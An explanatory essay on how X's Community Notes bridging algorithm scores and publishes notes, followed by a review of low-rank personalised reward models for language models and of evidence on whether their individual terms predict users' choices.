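People who join Community Notes write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note beneath the post only if the note's consensus score is high enough. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was called Twitter. Meta, TikTok and Google have since set up similar programmes.

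Few notes are ever published, although most ratings are favourable. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% had not-helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Nearly 60% of individual ratings were "helpful".

### From ratings to a score

X records the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

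μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the overall level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note intercept, which corresponds to the consensus utility t. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are positions on a single axis that the model learns from the ratings. Suppose μ is 0.5, the note intercept is 0.2, and two raters each have a leniency of 0.1. If the note is at 0.4 on the axis, the model predicts a rating of 1.0 from the rater at 0.5 and 0.6 from the rater at −0.5.

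A rater's leniency cancels out when they compare two items, but not when they rate each one separately. Goyal and colleagues show that the note intercept is close to an average of what is left of each rating after subtracting the rater's leniency, the product of the factors, and μ. With μ at 0.5 and a note at zero on the axis, "helpful" counts as 0.2 from a rater with leniency 0.3 and as 0.8 from a rater with leniency −0.3. Without the leniency term, a note would score higher just because lenient raters happened to see it.

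Ratings also make an absolute cut-off possible, since each one judges a note by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues developed the original algorithm at Twitter and described it in *Birdwatch* (2022). A note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was at most −0.08. Notes in between needed more ratings. The upper threshold is still typically 0.40, according to Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes for X. Alimohammadi and colleagues give the lower threshold as −0.05, citing X's guide.

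### Why one side's approval isn't enough

The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Wojcik and colleagues penalised intercepts more heavily because they considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one. The heavier penalty pushes the model to explain ratings by the raters' and notes' positions first, and to raise a note's intercept only for approval that those positions can't explain.

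Suppose ten raters all mark a note helpful. Let μ be 0.5, let nobody be especially lenient or strict, and hold the raters' positions fixed at 0.5 or −0.5. The note's intercept is then:

| Who rates the note helpful | Intercept penalty of 0.15 | Intercept penalty of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten raters on one side | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Five raters on each side | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When all ten raters are on one side, the model can explain much of their approval by moving the note towards them, which adds little penalty. When they come from both sides, moving the note towards one group makes the prediction worse for the other, so the model can explain everyone's approval only through the intercept. The one-sided note would almost reach the threshold if the penalties were equal, but with the actual penalties, even a thousand raters from one side would leave its score at 0.22.

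Selvam and colleagues' formula applies the penalty once per rating instead of once per parameter. This changes the two intercepts in the middle column to 0.21 and 0.43 but doesn't change the decision. The real algorithm also estimates the raters' positions, so the result depends on the rest of the data, as it did for the two blocs in the previous section.

### From the Birdwatch pilot to the production system

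The first version had little data, with a median of four ratings per note after 45 weeks. Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. They used a single axis because adding a second lowered the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add axes as the programme grew.

The algorithm ran twice. The first run gave each note a provisional label. The algorithm then removed raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters and ratings, and the second run fitted the model to the rest. From the beginning, then, a rater's agreement with the consensus affected whether their ratings counted.

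The same team tested the selected notes in surveys that showed people a potentially misleading tweet, randomly with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. The team used this survey to choose among algorithms, so a second survey of 46 notes in April 2022 is a fairer test of the chosen algorithm. In that survey, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

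In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. These results support the bridging rule as it worked in a small US pilot, but they don't directly test today's system.

X has since added many rules. *Two Fault Lines* lists additional models for particular topics and groups of raters, each still with a single axis. A note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note needs a minimum balance of helpful ratings. Other filters use raters' records and the reasons they select for their ratings. Selvam and colleagues add that X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts whether a note's status will flip, and collects more ratings on provisionally helpful notes during a stabilisation period.

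### A second axis of disagreement

*Two Fault Lines* refits the base model with two axes instead of one, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. It interprets the first axis as left versus right, because topics such as immigration and elections divide raters most strongly along it. It interprets the second as trust in institutions, and notes about Covid and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on that axis.

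An extra axis always absorbs some variation, even from noise. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the two axes still split the variation equally, but the second didn't help to predict held-out ratings. With real ratings it did:

| Number of axes | Error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second axis lowered the error by 6%, about a quarter as much as the first in absolute terms, and the third added almost nothing. These figures come from a smaller, later release of 55.7 million ratings, because X had withdrawn the larger file. A partial run on the original ratings also favoured two axes. The 6% gain isn't much larger than the roughly 4% that the Birdwatch team set aside in 2022, but with so many ratings it is much less likely to be noise.

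Goyal and colleagues argue against adding axes. They note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that most raters judge under 1% of notes, so extra axes may fit noise. The held-out test addresses much of the concern about noise. As for Congress, *Two Fault Lines* cites earlier work showing that strongly polarised parties can make votes look one-dimensional even when legislators disagree about several underlying issues.

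The researchers also tested whether the second axis describes raters or only the topics they rate. They estimated each rater's position without any notes on Covid or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on these two topics. Adding the second axis lowered the error by 0.064 for Covid and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did. Raters therefore seem to differ in a second lasting way that carries over between topics.

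That difference may not be trust in institutions. The second axis in this test had a correlation of about 0.26 in absolute value with each of the two axes in the main fit, and nobody measured the raters' trust directly. In the main fit, X's regional and language groups explain 7.1% of the variation on the second axis among active raters, so part of that variation may reflect where people live.

To see how the second axis relates to publication, the researchers took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that least divided raters along political lines, and sorted these by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the nearest fifth and 11.7% of those in the furthest. Notes further from zero tend to get fewer ratings, which also makes publication less likely, but the gap was large at every minimum number of ratings the researchers tried.

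Adding a second axis to X's model would not get these notes published under the present rule, because the refit gives them low intercepts with one axis and with two. But the one-axis model loses the information that raters at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful, so they look the same as notes that everyone finds mediocre.

### Should X publish notes that split the second axis?

Publishing these notes can be defended because raters on the left and the right judge them alike, and people usually expect political agreement from Community Notes. Blocking them may leave posts about vaccines or wars without a correction that both political sides would accept. But bridging means approval from people who usually disagree, whatever they disagree about, so a note that raters at one end of the second axis reject hasn't bridged that divide. Some of these notes may also be less helpful.

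*Two Fault Lines* recommends a model with more than one axis but leaves open whether to publish these notes. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the current rule, and requiring it across either one would be more permissive. The permissive rule would also allow notes that divide left from right but have agreement across the second axis. X publishes only 0.45% of those today, and publishing many more would mean no longer requiring agreement between left and right.

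Adding an axis to the current formula can make publication harder. Suppose 95% of a note's raters trust institutions and mark it helpful, while the other 5% distrust them and mark it not helpful. If both groups are evenly spread between left and right, a one-axis model averages over the disagreement because it can't represent it. The note gets an intercept of about 0.45 and passes. A two-axis model that places the groups at 0.5 and −0.5 on the second axis can explain the split almost entirely by position, and the intercept falls to nearly zero. So the one-axis system protects minorities on the political axis, but on any other axis the larger group mostly decides what is published.

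More ratings can't settle which divides a note should have to bridge, but evidence about how the unpublished notes affect readers would help. The Birdwatch surveys compared Democrats with Republicans, not people with high and low trust in institutions. A similar experiment with the unpublished notes could test whether they correct false beliefs among people who distrust institutions, or whether those people ignore the notes. If the notes correct false beliefs in both the high-trust and low-trust groups, the case for publishing them is much stronger, even if one group dislikes them.

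### Who supplies the ratings

In the data behind *Two Fault Lines*, the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. Their preferences therefore strongly influence where the axes lie, and the model also estimates their positions most precisely. On the political axis, 71.2% of notes fall on their writer's side, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may partly reflect the topics that people choose both to write about and to rate.

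Small languages have too few raters. The refit included only 1,921 notes in Greek script, with a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek rate to 11.68%, close to the overall rate, and the Korean rate from 14.19% to 22.83%. Of the ten language groups, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after adjustment, at 9.29%.

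The researchers therefore recommend recruiting more raters in these languages rather than lowering the threshold, because lowering it would make small communities easier to manipulate. The adjustment isn't perfect, since publication attracts ratings, and they identified languages only by script and accents.

### What happens after a note appears

X keeps updating the scores, so a published note can disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes on health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by accounts with many followers.

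Displaying a note on a post changes who rates it and how. Ratings per 15 minutes jumped by 39% on average when a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. Those who usually disagreed gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers removed their ratings and ran the algorithm again, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose most.

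They conclude that polarised or strategic rating, more than poor quality, explains the disappearances. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because bridging depends on the opinions of people who usually disagree with the writer, so removing their negative ratings will tend to raise a note's score whether or not those ratings were justified. Some notes probably also crossed the threshold by luck when they had few ratings, then fell back as more arrived. X's stabilisation period addresses this by collecting more ratings first.

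### Pressure to agree with the consensus

In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New members need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to see whether this led people on the smaller side of the axis to follow the majority.

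Several patterns fit that explanation. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their fitted agreement with a note's position fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of smaller-side raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

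Their model of this behaviour represents each rating as a weighted average of the person's honest opinion and the outcome they expect. Someone who puts 60% of the weight on an honest opinion of 1 and 40% on an expected outcome of 0 reports 0.6. The note scores then generally settle on the wrong values, even with unlimited ratings, because the scoring model treats guesses about the outcome as opinions.

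The data can't show that Rating Impact caused the change. Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around the same time, and in October 2022 it made notes visible to all its US users. Early users did shift more than newcomers, which is some evidence that new arrivals alone didn't drive the change. But Twitter didn't assign the new rule at random, so other changes in the programme could have affected early users differently.

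### Giving some raters more weight

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to judge raters by how predictable they are, given their leniency and position, instead of by whether they agree with the outcome. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average size of the error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

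Goyal and colleagues object that such weights favor the wrong people, because someone who votes strictly by political side or marks everything helpful is highly predictable. Independent-minded raters whose views don't fit the single axis would lose influence. In the researchers' data, these weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater was.

Their alternative is the multiplier on the consensus from the previous section. It gives more influence to raters whose ratings follow a note's estimated quality after the model has removed leniency and politics. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy, which could get notes onto posts sooner. However, they measured each model against its own later estimates, so a model could score well by converging quickly on a wrong answer.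 In simulations where the true quality was known and 30% of raters ignored it, the new method lowered the mean squared error from 0.194 to 0.143.

The true quality of real notes is unknown, so the method partly rewards agreement with the crowd, as CrowdBT does, although it first accounts for politics. If the model leaves out a second axis, people in the minority on that axis may look insensitive to quality and lose influence. Goyal and colleagues repeated their prediction and efficiency tests with two axes and still found gains, but those tests don't show whether the weights are fair to such a minority.

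Weighting may also limit coordinated manipulation. Using historical data, Selvam and colleagues found that small coordinated groups could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the core model's threshold. They didn't test X's other safeguards, and X has since added protections against this weakness. In simulated campaigns to suppress notes, Goyal and colleagues' weights reduced the change in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, so other defences would still be needed.

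## Individual reward functions for users of language models

Community Notes gives each note a single score because X either displays a note or doesn't. A chatbot can answer each user differently, so its developer can use the individual part of a low-rank model as well as the consensus. But a language model has too many possible responses for a table to hold a column for each one. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion texts of just two tokens. A low-rank reward model therefore has to compute a response's position on each component from its text.

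### Mixing shared reward functions

The simplest method of this kind is LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take a pretrained reward model and keep its *embedding* e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers that represents prompt x together with response y. They then learn a matrix V with one column for each *basis function*. Multiplying the embedding by a column gives the response's score on that function, and user u's reward is

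r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u.

The scores on the basis functions correspond to item factors, and w_u holds the user weights. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. Suppose one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity. A detailed response scores 2 points higher than a short one on the first function and 2 points lower on the second. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the difference in reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a 69% chance that this user picks the detailed response.

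Training fits V and everyone's weights together. Bose and colleagues average the loss over each user's comparisons before summing across users, so a person with ten comparisons counts as much as a person with a thousand. To generate responses as well as score them, a developer can train one language model for each basis function and combine the models' outputs according to the user's weights. Eight basis functions then require eight language models, regardless of the number of users.

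LoRe has no separate consensus term, but the rule that weights sum to one creates a hidden one. With K basis functions r_1 to r_K, the last weight is 1 minus the others, so

r_u = r_K + Σ w_k · (r_k − r_K),

where the sum runs over the first K − 1 functions. Here r_K has a weight of 1 for every user, as the consensus utility t does in crowdGPPL, and the K − 1 differences act as components. Any other basis function, or any fixed mixture of them, could take the place of r_K without changing a prediction. LoRe therefore leaves the consensus as undetermined as the comparisons do.

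### Opposite tastes and an explicit consensus

Non-negative weights cause a problem when there is only one basis function. Suppose Alice always prefers the longer response and Bob always prefers the shorter one. Both must have a weight of 1, so they share the same reward, and the best fit to their conflicting answers predicts that each picks the longer response 50% of the time. If weights can be negative, Alice can have +1 and Bob −1. When the longer response scores 2 points higher on the basis function, the model predicts that Alice picks it 88% of the time and Bob 12%.

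LoRe can represent the same two people with a second basis function that reverses the first. If the functions are g and −g, weights of a and 1 − a give a reward of (2a − 1) · g, which covers everything from Alice's taste to Bob's. One extra basis function is always enough to make up for the lack of negative weights. For example, two signed weights place each user at a point in a plane, and some triangle encloses any finite set of points in a plane. Three basis functions at its corners can then represent all of those users as mixtures, but not a new user whose tastes fall outside the triangle.

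Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of allowing negative weights, using 60 simulated users with fixed likes and dislikes among ten concepts. With one basis function, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of held-out comparisons, close to chance, while their method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two basis functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. A single signed direction could do this well only if the simulated tastes lay mostly along one line, which is the case where requiring nonnegative weights does the most harm.

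Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, also separates each user's weights into a shared part and a deviation:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V (w̄ + δ_u).

The shared direction V w̄ is an explicit consensus, and V δ_u is the individual deviation. Unlike crowdGPPL's t, this consensus has to be a combination of the same basis functions that describe people's differences. The loss includes a penalty of

λ_pop · ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²),

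where ‖·‖ is the length of a direction. As explained earlier, the settings that Eldagla and colleagues use make the consensus almost exactly the average over users. The penalties apply to the directions V w̄ and V δ_u rather than to the weights, so the researchers could use the same settings for any number of basis functions. Setting every δ_u to zero also turns the model into a single shared reward. Comparing the two versions shows how much the individual terms contribute.

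The two methods give users different amounts of influence during training. Eldagla and colleagues sum the loss over all comparisons, so people who answer more have a greater effect on V and on the shared direction. When a few very active people supply much of the data, as in Community Notes, how much influence each user gets could matter more than whether the weights are signed or non-negative.

### Where else the individual part can go

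*PAL* (2024) gives each user an *ideal point*, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. In the version that Bose and colleagues describe, a small neural network maps responses and ideal points into a common space before measuring distance. If a response lies at p and a user's ideal point at z, the score is

−‖p − z‖² = −‖p‖² + 2p · z − ‖z‖².

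The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. Of the other two, only the middle term differs between users. The first is therefore a kind of consensus, although the model can't adjust it without also changing the space in which it measures distance. In another version, the ideal point changes with the prompt and the score is a plain product. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

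*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models individual differences deeper in the network than LoRe does. It uses low-rank adaptation, a common way to adjust a large network by training relatively few parameters. This method freezes a matrix of the network's parameters and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and W. Here all users share B, and each user has their own W. The model can therefore process text differently for each person, whereas LoRe only varies how it combines a few final scores. This requires many more numbers per person. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, each user's W has 32,768 entries, while LoRe with eight basis functions needs eight weights. The paper proves that sharing B reduces the number of comparisons needed, apart from an error term that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are.

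Variational methods train one *encoder* for everybody instead of fitting each person's weights separately. The encoder is a network that reads a user's comparisons and outputs a description of that user's tastes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), the encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over possible tastes, then combines these distributions, giving more weight to the narrower ones. If one distribution has mean 1 and variance 0.25 and another has mean 0 and variance 1, the combined distribution has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. The user's weight on each basis function depends on how close the combined distribution is to one that represents that function.

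Lee and colleagues want the model to be less certain about people whose choices are inconsistent, but this formula doesn't achieve that. Two comparisons that suggest tastes of 1 and −1, each with variance 0.25, combine into an estimate of 0 with variance 0.125, which is narrower than either. The conflict has an effect only later. It spreads the user's weights more evenly, and the training loss shrinks reward differences when the weighted basis functions disagree. If two functions score a pair +2 and −2 and the user's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the shrinkage lowers the predicted probability from 73% to 66%. Someone known to like a mixture of styles gets the same reduction as someone the model has little data on.

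In P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation, the language model itself reads an embedding for each user along with the prompt (*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, 2024). One version builds each user's embedding as a mixture of a few shared ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this type on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each of their embeddings is as long as ten tokens. If a model represents a token with 4,096 numbers, a separate embedding would need 40,960 numbers per person, while a mixture of eight shared embeddings would need eight per person.

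The loss for each comparison has two parts:

α · (loss with the user's own embedding) + (1 − α) · (loss with a generic embedding).

Values of α between 0 and 1 train both the generic and the individual embeddings, while α = 1 trains only the individual ones and α = 0 trains only the generic one. The model uses the generic embedding for unknown users, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as capturing preferences common to all the training users. But the generic part of the loss fits everyone's comparisons without any user terms, so the embedding behaves more like a pooled reward than like the consensus t, and the preferences it captures can depend on which responses people happened to compare. Reversing a user's weights would reverse their preferences in LoRe if negative weights were allowed, but it doesn't necessarily do so here, because the language model processes embeddings nonlinearly.

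### Learning a new user from a few comparisons

With eight basis functions, LoRe's matrix V has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, and each user adds eight more. The table gives the totals for 1,000 users, based on the architectures that Bose and colleagues compared, all of which leave the embedding fixed.

| Model | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| LoRe | 40,768 |
| Variational preference learning, an earlier encoder method | 2,359,808 |
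| *PAL* | 2,400,064 |
| A separate linear reward for each person | 4,096,000 |

Nearly all the parameters in *PAL* and the encoder method belong to their shared neural networks. The encoder method's total doesn't grow with the number of users, so LoRe's advantage in size shrinks as users join.

When a new user arrives, LoRe freezes V and fits only that person's weights, using the same loss as before. *Preference Completion* (2015) also divides the problem this way, fitting a low-rank table by alternating between two simpler problems. With the item factors fixed, finding a person's weights is an ordinary classification task in which each comparison is an example and the person's choice is its label. *PAL* likewise keeps its prototypes fixed and learns only the new user's weights, whereas the encoder methods compute a description of the new user without further fitting.

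LoRe can make a confident prediction from a single comparison, even though it fits only a few weights per user. Suppose the frozen functions reward detail and brevity, as before, and a newcomer, Carol, picks the detailed response in her first comparison. The loss is lowest when detail gets all the weight, so LoRe predicts that she will choose detail 88% of the time. If she picks the detailed response in three of four such pairs, her weight on detail falls to 0.77 and the prediction to 75%. LoRe's published loss has no shrinkage, so only the cap of 1 on each weight limits the first estimate. A normal prior on Carol's reward difference, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, would lower the first prediction to 60%. The penalty on δ_u in Reward Basis Decomposition also shrinks the estimate, but towards the average user instead of towards indifference.

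With eight basis functions, a newcomer has seven free weights, because the sum fixes the eighth. Newcomers in Bose and colleagues' experiment on PRISM gave an average of 3.87 comparisons each. That is too few to determine seven weights, because many different sets of weights will fit the answers about equally well. Their other experiments used 9 or 50 comparisons per newcomer. *PAL* reports the same difficulty in simulations. Using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7% when there was enough data, but with too few comparisons per user, learning diverse preferences could make predictions worse.

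The basis functions also have to differ from each other, since shifting weight between two nearly identical functions has almost no effect. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, using reward models that mix several scoring functions, called experts. A router sets the experts' weights according to the prompt instead of the user. Ordinary training produced experts with similar scores and a router that weighted them almost equally. The researchers then added loss terms that favour distinct experts and uneven weights. To adapt the model to a particular set of preferences, they updated only the router. With 50 examples, this raised accuracy on a personalisation benchmark by 25.8 percentage points when the experts were distinct and by 9.6 points when they weren't.

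### How many comparisons the shared part needs

Statisticians have studied this question for fixed lists of items. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) penalises the *nuclear norm*, a measure of a table's size that is small when a few components explain most of the table. The paper proves that a finite number of comparisons recovers the table of preferences to within a bounded error, with high probability. Penalising squared item factors and user weights has a similar effect, because the smallest possible penalty for a given table is proportional to its nuclear norm. Yi and colleagues' r log m result also assumes a fixed list.

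For text, the number of parameters grows with the length of the embedding instead of the number of items. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 PRISM users with an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total. A LoRe model with eight basis functions has 37,912 parameters, about fifteen per comparison. Even a single pooled direction has 4,096, so it can usually match all 2,470 answers exactly, whether or not it has learned anything about preferences. How well any of these models predicts new choices therefore depends heavily on its penalties, when training stops, and how much the pretrained embedding already captures.

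### How different the users must be

A system can't learn a component of reward that none of its users cares about, however many comparisons it collects. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proposes a condition on user diversity and presents it as necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. User u's reward for response y to prompt x is λ_u · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of scores shared by all users and λ_u holds the user's weights, which can be negative. In each round, a user drawn at random from a fixed, finite group sends a prompt. The system samples responses, favoring those it currently scores highly, and the user chooses among them. The system then refits φ and all the weights. Its *regret* in that round is how much less the user would value its top-ranked response than the best one available.

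Kang makes two main assumptions:

- The true model belongs to a known set of candidates. The set is compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and includes its own limits, and rewards vary continuously within it.
- Under every candidate, each user has a single best response to almost every prompt, and it beats all the others by at least some fixed margin.

A wrong candidate can have nearly correct weights but shared scores that are off by g(x, y), where g excludes any constant that affects all responses to a prompt equally. This error changes user u's reward by λ_u · g. Averaged over users, the squared change is gᵀGg, where G is the average of λ_u λ_uᵀ. Kang's diversity condition requires the average of gᵀGg over prompts and responses to stay above some positive number for every wrong candidate that causes regret, however close its weights are to the true ones.

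If the condition holds, the system's total regret never exceeds a fixed bound. If it fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For a system that learns from stored comparisons, the number needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows as log(1/ε).

A simpler sufficient condition for diversity is that G has full rank, so that every direction matters to at least one user. Disagreement alone isn't enough. If half the users have weights of (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), they disagree, but we can't learn anything about the second component from their choices. With weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), we could learn about both components.

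The bounds can be very loose. Kang's formula gives about 214,000 additional comparisons for each tenfold reduction in ε when users choose between two responses, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every harmful candidate's expected loss is at least 0.1 above the true model's. In simulations with ten users, regret nearly stopped accumulating well before the end of 400,000 rounds. Those users met the diversity condition, so the simulations don't show what happens without it.

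Kang's assumptions of a fixed margin and compactness also seem to guarantee diversity by themselves, in which case the result about what happens without diversity would never apply. If an error in φ doesn't change any current user's rewards, it doesn't change their best responses either, so it causes no regret. A small enough change in rewards can't overcome the margin, and compactness rules out a series of harmful errors whose effects on rewards shrink towards zero. Kang's theorem for stored comparisons is consistent with this, since it assumes only the margin and compactness.

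Diversity matters more clearly for people outside the original group, whom the theorem doesn't cover. If none of the training users cares whether a response is formal, their comparisons contain no signal for learning a basis function for formality. Then no choice of weights on the frozen functions will represent the preference of a newcomer who cares a lot about formality, even if they answer hundreds of questions.

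## Whether the individual terms predict real people's choices

A low-rank reward model can predict choices more accurately than an ordinary reward model without having learned anything about individuals, because training on a new dataset teaches it what the people in that dataset tend to prefer. To isolate the effect of the individual terms, researchers can compare the model with a pooled model trained on the same data, or compare its predictions of each person's choices using that person's weights with its predictions using somebody else's. Most such comparisons on real users of language models have found a small gain or none.

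### Setting every individual deviation to zero

Eldagla and colleagues fitted Reward Basis Decomposition to Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by 15,000 people in five countries. They sampled 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 usable comparisons; the median in the sample was 225. They held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. All their models used the same embeddings from Skywork, a pretrained reward model. Skywork's own score, which they call the base reward model, was higher for the preferred response in 64.0% of held-out comparisons.

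The full model did better by 3.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. This gain came from the shared direction, since setting every user's deviation to zero, which leaves only that direction, changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The individual terms gave no benefit at any of the nine penalty strengths the researchers tried, including no penalty, so too heavy a penalty on deviations probably didn't hide individual tastes. They also gave no benefit among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

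Another experiment fitted the model to 140 users, froze the shared parts, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 new users.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With the user's own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to a new user never worked better than using the shared direction, which scored 2.9 points higher than the base reward model on users outside its training data. But because the basis was frozen, this test could detect only tastes learned from the first 140 users' data.

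The result was the same on PRISM, which has far less data per person. Across 1,029 users, a person's own direction predicted their held-out choices about as well as another user's direction, chosen at random. The shared direction scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the base reward model.

The shared direction seems to reflect real agreement among the people in each dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, nearly matching the 67.2% predicted by the second half's own direction. But the direction learned on PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the base reward model did, so the agreement depends partly on the people, prompts and responses in a dataset.

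### What the planted preferences rule out

A method that can't detect individual tastes would also have produced these results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could detect tastes they had planted in the data.

The first control used the 60 simulated users from the earlier comparison with LoRe. They all judged the same pool of responses, and for 37% of distinct pairs at least two users disagreed. A single shared direction scored 52.2%, close to chance, while each user's own direction scored 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. Each simulated user made 240 comparisons, similar to the Community Alignment median, so the method can learn strong tastes from that much data.

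The second control used the real response embeddings from PRISM. The researchers chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per user, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. Each user's own direction scored 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone.

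These controls rule out a general failure of the fitting method, and they show that 15 comparisons can be enough when a taste is strong and many people share it. They don't show that the method would find a weak taste. The smallest signal planted in PRISM was half the length of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and the researchers tested no strength between that and zero. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would be about 1/64 of the total length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large as that part. Real differences are uneven, which would make the ratio smaller for some directions.

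The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn. They never contradicted themselves, and the researchers left out pairs about which a user was nearly indifferent. Their tastes were defined by directions in the embedding space, so the control didn't include tastes for anything the embedding doesn't record. Even so, the method matched only about half of the users more closely to their own planted direction than to anyone else's.

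### A formatting fault in LoRe's released code

LoRe's published results, by contrast, suggest that individual terms help predict people's choices. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for a pooled model, although users supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. Accuracy was as high for new users as for those in the training data.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code as a baseline, they found a fault in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation. The held-out data had the same formatting, so testing didn't expose the problem.

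They report that LoRe's accuracy was about 98% before they corrected the formatting and about 59% afterwards, no better than the base reward model. They also discarded the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. In a separate error, the code took the pretrained model's reward direction from a column of an internal layer instead of from the layer that produces the score.

Eldagla and colleagues write that the bug affected the published accuracies, as indicated by their private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. That account comes from one side of the exchange. The bug also doesn't fully explain the published table, because a pooled model could have used the punctuation just as easily, yet Bose and colleagues' pooled model scored only 62.5%. The 98% comes from the later run of the released code and does not appear in LoRe's paper. The 71.0% is weak evidence for individual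 terms until someone reproduces it on correctly formatted data.

A later comparison supports the lower estimate. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe on PRISM with nearly the same rule for selecting users. LoRe scored 63.0%, and their pooled model scored 64.4%. The punctuation fault probably didn't affect this comparison, because both models should have scored far higher if punctuation had separated the two responses in their data.

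On Community Alignment, with the corrected code, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted about 61% of the held-out ones. With eight basis functions, it had more parameters than training comparisons and no penalty to limit overfitting. With one basis function, it scored only 0.4 points below the base model. The low score is evidence against fitting a large basis without such a penalty, and weaker evidence on whether people's tastes are low-rank.

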